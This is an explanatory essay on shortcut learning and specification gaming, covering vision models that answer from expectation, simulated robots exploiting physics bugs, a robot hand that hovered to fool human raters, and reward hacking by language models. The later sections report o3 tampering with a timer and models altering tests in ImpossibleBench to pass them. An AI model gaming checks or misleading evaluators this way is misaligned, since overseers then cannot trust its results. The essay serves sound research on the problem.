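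### Equal scores, different rules

In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. It learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures where position no longer matched shape. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was what mattered.

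*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and test score don't determine which of several rules a network learns. Two networks with the same design and training pictures can learn different rules because training starts from random numbers. One may rely mainly on the grass and the other mainly on the cow, but if both score 95% on the test set, their developer has no reason to prefer either. Given 100 pictures of cows on beaches, the first might recognize 10 and the second 90.

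This makes an ordinary test score a poor guide to how a network will perform after a distribution shift. It also limits what a single failure proves, because a second network from the same training process might not have failed. The developer can find out which network to use only by testing both on pictures of cows without grass or grass without cows.

### Counting the legs of altered animals

Multimodal models are trained on text and on far more varied pictures than these classifiers. This training gives them many facts about the objects in pictures, and those facts can also serve as shortcuts. A model asked how many legs a bird in a picture has can count them, or it can recognise the bird and answer "two" without counting.

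*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used altered pictures to test whether models answer from what is in the picture or from memory of the familiar version. The researchers added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to dogs and other mammals, and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and also changed flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17%, and only 2% for animal legs. About three quarters of all answers would have been right for the familiar version. Removing the background raised the average to 38%, so the background was part of what led the models to expect the familiar version.

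Newer models do much better on this test. Their figures come from two publications by the developer ByteDance Seed, the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and *Seed2.0*, a web page about its next series of models.

| Model | Score on the altered-picture test | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models from 2025 | 17.1% | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 High | 21.7% | ByteDance Seed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2% | ByteDance Seed |
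| GPT-5.4 High | 42.8% | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 80.6% | ByteDance Seed |

Small differences in this table mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16% in the original experiment and 24% in ByteDance's table, so the scoring methods probably differ. But the rise from 17% to 80% is far too large to be explained by scoring differences. It is unclear whether the models now count what is in pictures in general or have only become good at this test, which has been public since May 2025.

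Tests with new pictures suggest that the general problem persists. For *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. The models gave these answers without reasoning step by step, and letting four of them reason first added only about 4 percentage points.

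*DecoyCount* (2026) tested some of the strongest models of autumn 2026 on counting questions with a tempting wrong answer, the decoy. GPT-6 Astra answered 43% correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 25%. Five of the six models gave a decoy more often than the right number. With a cue, GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 65% and Claude Fable 5.1's to 38%, which suggests that the models could have correctly answered many of the questions they got wrong without it.

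### Inability or expectation

When a model gives the wrong number of legs, poor counting is unlikely to be the reason if the number is small. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), which used plain dots instead of animals, every model scored at or near the maximum for up to four dots, and Gemini 3.7 Flash remained fairly reliable up to about 150. Three legs on a bird is well within this range. In Alzahrani's test, 77% of the wrong answers were also exactly the usual number, whereas poor counting would produce more varied errors.

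Information about the extra leg also seems to reach the model. Vo and colleagues found that a simple program could read the correct leg count 95% of the time from the output of the part of a model that converts a picture into numbers. The information appears to get lost later, when the model produces its answer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to bring out a model's ability to count legs by giving it examples. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they showed it pictures of other animals, some with an abnormal number of legs, and gave the correct count for each. A few examples would hardly teach a model to count legs if it couldn't already. They did the same for colours, shapes, directions and positions. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open model, by 27 percentage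 points on altered pictures and by only 3 on normal ones.

In terms of the distinction between competence and performance, the models already had much of the competence. But the examples reduced this model's accuracy at counting legs on normal animals by 6 points, presumably because it was now counting instead of recalling the usual number, and its counting was less reliable than its memory.

Vo and colleagues had also tried examples, without success, and replies from some of their models disputed whether the examples were valid. The two groups tested different models, and Wang's team balanced its examples so that every answer appeared equally often, which may explain the different results.

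A model's expectations can override its instructions as well as the picture. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, showed finished games such as noughts and crosses to 14 models and asked who had won. Under the normal rules, the models were right 67% of the time. When they were told that three in a row loses, their accuracy on the same boards fell to 53%. Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless words KAP and POM, and accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63%. The models could see the boards and follow the reversed rule, but the word "winner" apparently led them to apply the usual one.

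### When relying on context is an error

Using context can be reasonable, and in a blurred picture the surroundings may be the best evidence there is. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although they cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. At Kenwood High School, a system that took into account that football practice had just ended would have had a reason to doubt that the object was a gun.

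The usual number of legs is good evidence too. Nearly every real dog has four, so what looks like a fifth in a photograph is more likely to be a tail or part of another dog. A sensible observer combines what the picture seems to show with what was likely beforehand, which statisticians call Bayesian reasoning. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) compares models to such observers, but describes the models as biased.

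This defence is weaker when the picture is clearer. In the cow and camel example, going by the sand was the better guess when shapes were 93% reliable, but would have been an error when they were 99.9% reliable. Relying on context is an error when the object is clear enough to settle the question. It is also an error when the background no longer predicts the answer. On a beach where all the animals are cows, even the 93% shape rule is far better than the sand. A network can't detect from one picture that the beach has only cows, but whoever installs the camera can find out which animals live there.

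By the first standard, the models in Alzahrani's test made errors, since people needed only a few seconds to see that the rabbit had four ears. To check whether the models failed because they had not been warned, Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. The models' average accuracy on the altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. People given the same instruction scored 97.8%, about the same as without it.

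Five-legged dogs are rare, but some jobs, such as checking machines for missing screws, consist of looking for exceptions. An inspector who assumes that every screw is there is useless, however often the assumption is right. The models did worst when parts were missing. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures in which Alzahrani's team had removed something, compared with 22–36% of those in which it had added something.

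*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes tests of GPT-5 on original and edited versions of medical and industrial pictures. On the medical pictures, GPT-5 answered 61% of questions correctly for the originals and 32% for the edited versions. Two thirds of its answers about the edited versions were what one would reasonably expect if the pictures hadn't been edited. On the industrial pictures, it did better with the edited versions (85%) than with the originals (73%), so expectation doesn't override the picture in every kind of task.

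## How do simulated robots exploit errors in the physics?

A simulated robot exploits an error in the physics when training finds a movement that works in the simulator but wouldn't work in the real world. Relying on such an error, like relying on the grass behind the cows, earns a high score in training but fails elsewhere. A classifier picks up only the shortcuts that are common in its training pictures, but a robot's policy influences which situations it meets in training. Even if the simulator is wrong in only one situation out of a million, training can find that situation and then bring the robot back to it every time.

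Most of the famous cases come from two collections of researchers' own accounts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories about programs that evolve, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 from other kinds of machine learning. Both teams picked stories that were surprising, so we can't tell from them how common exploits are.

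### How training finds the errors

Many of the older cases involve simulated evolution. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. A program scored each creature in a physics simulator, copied the best ones with random changes, and repeated this over many generations.

Sims wrote that any bugs in the simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures" (quoted in Langdon's bibliography of the field). Suppose one creature in a population of 300 happens to trigger an error that doubles its speed, and the fastest creatures leave five copies each. Five creatures exploit the error in the next generation, 25 in the one after and 125 in the third, and by the fourth the whole population does. An engineer who tried 300 random movements would have seen one odd result and might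 have ignored it.

Reinforcement learning can also produce policies that exploit simulator errors. It makes a policy more likely to repeat the actions that came before an unusually high reward, whether the reward came from skill or from a fault in the program. High average accuracy in the simulator does little to prevent this. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator may be 99% accurate and still be wrong about one crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly.

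Some surprising results involve no error in the physics. When Sims scored creatures by their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds, the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the fault was in the scoring rule. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended. Exploiting a physics error is a special case, in which the scoring rule would work if the simulated world behaved like the real one.

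### Free energy from twitching

Sims also bred creatures to swim, and some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way of advancing in time steps, which treats a body's velocity and the force on it at the start of a step as constant until the next step. This is nearly accurate for a slow stroke. But a part that reverses direction many times a second keeps moving the old way until the step ends, when it should already have turned back, and this overshoot gives it extra energy.

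For a mass on a spring, the extra energy is easy to calculate. Let x be the position of the mass, v its velocity, w its frequency in radians per second, and h the length of a step. The spring accelerates the mass by −w²x, so Euler's method gives

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + w²x²), where the first term comes from the motion and the second from the stretched spring. Putting in the new values gives

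new E = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²]

When one multiplies out the brackets, the two terms that contain xv cancel, and the rest is

new E = (1 + (hw)²) × E

A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant, but here each step multiplies it by 1 + (hw)². (Roussel (2019), in *Symplectic integration methods*, derives the same factor in terms of the spring's stiffness and the mass.)

With steps of 0.01 seconds and w = 1, a swing takes about six seconds and the energy grows by 0.01% per step, or 1% per second, which hardly anyone would notice. With w = 50, which is about eight swings a second, the energy grows by 25% per step and would be about five billion times as large after one second.

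Drag from the water removes energy, which helps explain why ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the fault. If drag removes 1% of a body part's energy in each step, the part still slows down much as it should at w = 1, where the error adds only 0.01%. At w = 10, the error adds 1% and roughly cancels the drag. Above w = 10, the part gains energy from nothing, and a search that rewards speed will favour creatures that move in this range.

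Shorter steps reduce the error without removing it. Halving the step cuts the slow swing's gain from 1% per second to 0.5%, but Durham University's *Harmonic motion* shows for a pendulum that Euler's method adds energy at every step, however short. The semi-implicit Euler method, which Roussel also describes, works better and requires changing one line of the program. It calculates the new position first, then uses that instead of the old position to calculate the new velocity. As long as the steps are short compared with the swing, the energy varies slightly around the right value instead of growing. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched the simulator, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

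### Errors in contact and arithmetic

Contact causes even more trouble, because the software has to push overlapping bodies apart, and programs differ in how fast they do it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two simulators used most in robotics benchmarks. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap over several steps. PhysX treats it as hard and pushes the bodies apart within one step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set.

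A creature that can cause overlaps on purpose can gain energy from any such push. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the software detected the collision. The correction then pushed the cells back up. By vibrating in this way, the robots drifted quickly across the ground without walking. To prevent this, the researchers damped movements at ground contact, raised the minimum number of cells and changed how the simulator set the length of a time step.

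Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their body parts together in a certain way. In the video game NERO, players put up walls to teach robots to walk around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that used a little-known bug in the game's engine to carry them straight up the walls. The developers had to remove the bug before the robots learned to walk around the walls.

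In 1997, software that Robert Feldt was evolving to brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier exploited an arithmetic error in the simulation. Each plane hooked a cable, and the software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to it. The plane had to stop quickly, with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but the search almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number representing it exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 99,999, so the program recorded no stress. On a real carrier, the same controllers would wreck the plane. A check that rejected impossible forces would have prevented the exploit, and the incident led to early work on using evolution to find software bugs.

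Fixing one error may only lead the search to another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy and supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists ruled that out, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Sims had more luck fixing errors one at a time. That can work when a simulator has only a few bugs, but a formula that holds only near the arrangements people normally study may go wrong almost everywhere else.

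### OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a much longer search. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, among boxes and ramps that the players could move and lock in place. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received any direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

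In early versions, the playing area had no boundary. Some hiders picked up an object to hide behind and ran away with it indefinitely. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers stopped this by adding walls and a penalty for going too far outside the playing area. The paper lists the penalty as 10 points.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

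A real person couldn't travel on a box this way, because someone standing on a box can push forward only by pushing the box backward. In the game, a movement command applied a force directly to the player, even when the player wasn't touching the ground, so a player who held on to the box below moved with it. Baker and colleagues attribute the surfing to the design of the environment. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator, but it seems fairer to say that MuJoCo correctly calculated the effect of a force that the game should never have applied. The obvious fix would have been to apply the force only to players on the ground, but the researchers left the rule alone. The hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter, although teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

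Other tricks depended on errors in how the simulation handled contact. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers found that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub's summary of the project. OpenAI commented that agents quite often find unintended ways to use an environment or its physics.

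Hundreds of millions of games test a simulator far more than any human team would. Those games also produced the shelters and the division of labour among the hiders, which the researchers admired. They were looking for strategies like those a person might invent, but strategies that relied on bad physics could earn reward too.

### A humanoid that slid on its hips

A rule that saves computing time can also prevent unwanted behaviour. In a standard test, a simulated humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible, and the program usually ends the trial when the body drops below a certain height. This avoids wasting computing time on a robot that has already fallen. It also makes training more stable, because thrashing after a fall might otherwise give a poor score to ten seconds of good walking.

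Dharna and colleagues print an account by Batra and colleagues, who removed the height limit to see what would happen. They were searching for as many different gaits as possible, distinguished by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Without the limit, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly ever touched the ground, although a contact time of zero had seemed impossible for a walking robot.

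Restoring the height limit prevents this, but it's not clear that anything needed fixing, since the researchers had asked for unusual gaits and this was one. The account also doesn't describe any error in the physics. A real robot might be able to slide on its hips too, although this would probably scrape the casing and depend heavily on the floor. In a similar case from Lehman's collection, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

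### Learned simulators

Programmers wrote the physics in all of these cases, but a simulator can also be a neural network, called a world model, that has learned from recordings to predict what will happen next. A world model can need less computation than a hand-written simulator, and it can imitate things whose rules nobody has written down. But its predictions are reliable only in situations similar to those in its recordings.

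Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a world model on a version of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, and another learned from recordings of random play to predict the next list and whether the player would die. The researchers then evolved a small policy entirely inside these predictions and tested it in the actual game.

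In the first experiments, the policy found a way of moving that often kept the predicted monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear, which no move in the real game can do. Ha and Schmidhuber add that the policy received the world model's internal numbers as its input, which is like letting a player look into the game's memory while playing.

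They dealt with this by adding noise. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the software picks among possible next moments, and higher temperatures make the fireballs less predictable.

| Temperature | Average survival in the world model (steps) | Average survival in the real game (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
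| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the policies with near-perfect scores in the world model had learned nothing useful. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the work, reports that at the lowest temperature the predicted monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so a policy could survive there without dodging or using a trick. At a temperature of 1.15, the world model was harder than the real game, and the policy trained in it did better in the real game. At higher temperatures, the added noise made the world model too hard to learn in. Noise helps because a trick such as putting out fireballs works only if the world model responds the same way each time, while general skill at dodging doesn't depend on that.

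*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows how the recordings used to train a simulator can lead policies to exploit its errors. Singh studied a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and rebuilt it from the ten recorded walks its developers released. The recordings contain 200 seconds of trotting and no falls. Singh trained policies in three of the rebuilt world models and then ran them in a conventional physics simulation of the robot.

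The policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics simulation, although at most 0.2% of their episodes in the world models had ended in a fall. Their scores inside the world models were no guide to this, ranging from 3.8 to 5.1, while a policy trained in the developers' own world model scored 2.1 and fell in only 10% of its physics episodes. A network trained on data without falls has little basis for predicting one, so training a policy inside it does not discourage the movements that lead to falls. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt models the true events leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

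The missing falls were probably only part of the explanation. The failed policies also reached states about seven times as far from the recordings as those the developers' policy visited, and the recordings covered only about an eighth of the walking commands used in training. Singh next trained world models on 6 million time steps of much more varied movement, but policies trained in these models didn't walk either. In one model, the policy learned to end each episode at once, because the penalty for entering states where the model's predictions were uncertain outweighed any reward for walking. Singh traced part of this failure to two mistakes in building the new models, so the result doesn't show that better recordings are useless.

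Singh built the physics simulation for this audit by hand and did not test a real robot. The simulation was good enough that the developers' released policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground.

Better average accuracy also does not guarantee working policies. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' world model and trained each a little further on new data. All 18 became better at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 then produced policies that failed. Taking a policy already known to walk and running it in each world model was a much better guide than prediction accuracy to which ones would produce walking policies.

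Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator to be harder to exploit. Their method looks for the policy with the largest difference between the total reward the simulator predicts and the total it would earn in the real world, corrects the simulator for that policy, and repeats. In tests on a simple two-dimensional task, this reduced the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered to policies, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible performance. A walking robot can move in far more ways than a point on a plane, so the policy with the largest difference would be harder to find.

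### When the simulator causes the failure

Errors in the physics can also work against a robot. Zhou and colleagues examined popular benchmarks that test robot policies on simulated household tasks, and found many recorded failures in which the policy had done its job. In one, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can into a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, though the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy.

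The team wrote a program, SimuGuard, that records every time step, flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or the robot could move them, and replays an episode exactly except for one changed setting. The fault was in the benchmark's version of PhysX. PhysX uses small triangles to measure the distance between two objects, and this version treated any triangle below a certain size as having no area. Some pieces of a thin basket wall were below that size. PhysX then calculated that the can and the wall overlapped, typically by 21.5 millimetres, when they were about 15 millimetres apart.

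The software removed the whole overlap within one step. Covering 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, enough to throw a can out of a basket. In a test with 300 positions of the can, MuJoCo removed the same overlaps over about 39 milliseconds and threw the can in 5% of cases, compared with 91% for PhysX.

On five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA failed 44 times. Such a false push occurred in 40 of those episodes, though it may not have caused all 40 failures. When the researchers replayed the robot's recorded actions but limited how fast the software could separate the objects, 21 of the 40 succeeded. The pushes had also produced some lucky successes, for example when a can flew up and landed back in the basket, and 10 of these failed in the replay. Overall, the policy's success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%.

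Repairing the fault had a clearer effect than slowing the push. With a smaller limit on triangle size, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the original software, and none of the 100 contained a false push. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, had been failing in the same way, so the policy's skill was not the problem.

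The fault also changed which policy looked best. In the original scores for the five tasks, HyVLA had 90.0% and LingBot-VA 83.1%. HyVLA is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a multimodal model, and it turns camera images and an instruction into movements. After the repair, HyVLA succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes and LingBot-VA in 98, a difference too small to show which is better. Across five models, the repaired simulator gave the same ranking as tests on a real robot, and the original simulator didn't.

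False pushes barely affect most benchmark scores. Only 12 of LingBot-VA's 146 failures on its other 45 tasks contained one, and the researchers found few on the benchmarks that use MuJoCo. But anyone who watched only the video of the can would have blamed the robot, because the push happens between two camera frames.

### From the simulator to a real robot

Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the drop in a policy's performance when it moves from simulation to the actual machine. Much of the gap comes from ordinary inaccuracies in the simulation that policies have not learned to exploit. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to motor behaviour and communication delays, and adds that errors in modelling contact with the ground make walking policies markedly worse. These inaccuracies are harder to spot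 than an obvious glitch such as a flying can, because a simulated motor that responds a few hundredths of a second too early still produces a walk that looks normal.

For walking, engineers have greatly narrowed the gap between simulation and reality. They measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match, train a separate model of its motors, and vary the simulated physics during training so that a policy can't depend on one exact version. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots whose policies were trained in simulation. Robot hands are further behind. Turning an object involves many small contacts at once, and fingertip sensors and motor models are still too poor for simulation to match a real hand well.

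Training on real equipment avoids errors in simulated physics, but the result can still depend on accidental features of the training environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that engineers would normally use for timing. The winning circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio and picking up a signal from the laboratory, so it might have produced nothing in another room.

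*ConCent* (2026) uses a single demonstration on real equipment to keep simulated robot hands from exploiting contacts that never occur in reality. It adjusts the shapes in the simulator until the simulated object moves as the real one did, then extracts the sequence of contacts and trains the policy to reproduce it. This presumably also makes it harder for the policy to find a better way of handling the object than the demonstrator's.

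## Does exploiting a loophole show that a system misunderstood its task?

A system may exploit a loophole because it doesn't know what its designer wants, or because it does know but its training has rewarded something else. The behavior can look identical either way. The box-surfing seekers and the vibrating soft robots exploited faults in programs. In another well-known case, the physics worked properly, and the system exploited the judgment of a person looking at a screen.

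Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. Instead, the hand positioned itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported this as a side effect of a new training method that OpenAI had developed with DeepMind.

### Training by human choices

The method is for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to put into a formula, such as a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe three processes that run side by side:

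1. A policy, which begins by moving at random, controls the robot and learns by trial and error to increase a reward.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from the policy's attempts, each one or two seconds long. A person marks which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that it's impossible to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its output serves as the policy's reward.

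The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If two clips have totals A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B)

If the reward model gives two clips totals of 3 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 88%. Equal totals give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. For the backflip, about 900 choices were enough, and a person made them in less than an hour, while the policy practised for 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip.

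With this method, the researchers could convey that the hand should hold the object only through the evaluators' choices, and the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. A flat picture gives little information about depth, so a claw well in front of a ball can look much like a claw around it. If evaluators can't tell the two apart, they will pick each about half the time over many pairs, and the reward model will fit those choices best by giving both the same total reward. Grasping requires getting the fingers around the ball and closing them without knocking it away, while hovering only requires stopping somewhere on the line between the camera and the ball. Trial and error will probably find hovering first, and after that nothing in the reward favours learning to grasp.

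OpenAI dealt with this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. They could then prefer real grasps to fake ones, and the reward model could learn the difference. (The post gives no figures for how well the hand grasped afterwards.)

The repair also needed new choices, because hovering still scored highly under the old ones. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, without adding new ones, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over.

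### Three readings of the robot hand

The agent very likely had no concept of grasping, since its network started from random numbers and had encountered only this task. But that only partly explains why it hovered. Even with a perfect concept of grasping, it would have earned the same reward by hovering as by grasping, with less effort. An agent that starts without the concept can also learn to grasp if the evaluators see depth.

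A second reading is that the agent had no instruction to misunderstand, because it received only a stream of numbers. This is mostly right but slightly overstated.

The evaluators' choices contained evidence about what they wanted, but the agent had no background knowledge to interpret it with. A person who saw the same clips and choices, without any instructions, would probably guess that the goal was to pick up the ball, because people know what hands are for.

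Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, favour a third reading, in which the fault lies in how the designer specified the task, not in the learning algorithm. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so a camera angle that hides depth is also a specification mistake. In another of their examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

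Krakovna and colleagues compare such tricks with the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal. Flipping the block was just as unexpected, and Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. People admire the move and not the flip because they wanted to win at Go and didn't want an upside-down block. If so, calling something a loophole describes how the behaviour relates to people's wishes and tells us little about what the system understood.

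Blaming the specification is not enough, because every specification is incomplete. For the Lego task, the designer would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that the two blocks line up. People often leave out such details when they ask each other for things, and they usually get what they want because the listener fills in the gaps. We would partly blame a builder who delivered the upside-down block. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether agents could correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. To do so, an agent would need the third of the five abilities, grasping the purpose of the task, and its training would have to give it some reason to act on that purpose.

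The same puzzle arises without a human judge in the case of a boat-racing agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

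Circling the lagoon doesn't show that the agent failed to understand racing. A person who understood racing perfectly might well do the same if they were paid by the point.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Fixing the reward doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood its task. An agent that follows its reward will change its behaviour when the reward changes, whether it lacked a concept, lacked information about what was intended, or had both and ignored them. The white lines therefore show that the evaluators' view was part of the cause, but they don't show what the agent knew.

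Other observations would be more informative. If the hand still failed to grasp after long training with a correct reward, or could grasp only the ball it had practised on, that would suggest a missing concept. Researchers could also check whether the policy's network encodes the difference between holding a ball and merely hiding it. To test whether the agent lacked information about their intent, they could tell it what they wanted and leave the loophole open. If the agent stopped exploiting the loophole, the information had been missing. If it continued, and could use the information in other ways, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

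Nobody could run that last test on the hand or the boat, because neither agent could take in a sentence. Language models can.

### Models that can state the intent

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of other tasks. In one case it tampered with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended this kind of solution, and it answered no every time.

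This is very unlike the robot hand. Dharna and colleagues argue more generally that common sense hasn't ended gaming, and that the broad knowledge of modern models can even make it worse. In one of their cases, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each one required, in order to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. In a trial starting from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely listed extra skills as necessary, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code.

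Nobody asked the puzzle writer whether its comments were true, so the case doesn't establish that it could have said what the researchers wanted. In another of their cases, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which can make any monster look like the Oracle, and the scoring program counted this as success. A language model had helped to supply the agent's reward, but the agent itself had no language, so it couldn't have said what the researchers wanted.

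Multimodal models can also game their scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) mentions models that inflate the boxes they draw around objects instead of locating the objects properly. As with the hand, this behaviour doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

### When the instructions rule out the loophole

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes close to the missing experiment. It takes programming tasks with automatic tests and changes the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might specify a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions give priority to the description, so a model can pass the altered tests only by disobeying them.

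In one version, the researchers kept the original test and added another that required a different result for the same input. A legitimate program can't pass both, and it is hard to see how a model could do so by accident. To pass both, it has to alter the tests or write code that handles them as special cases, which suggests that it has registered the conflict in some form.

On short tasks of this kind, the rate of gaming depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. With loose wording, OpenAI's GPT-5 gamed up to 92% of the tasks. Under strict instructions to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to shape the code around the tests, it gamed 1%, so most of GPT-5's gaming on these tasks came from unclear instructions. With the same strict wording, o3's rate fell less, from over 85% to 33%.

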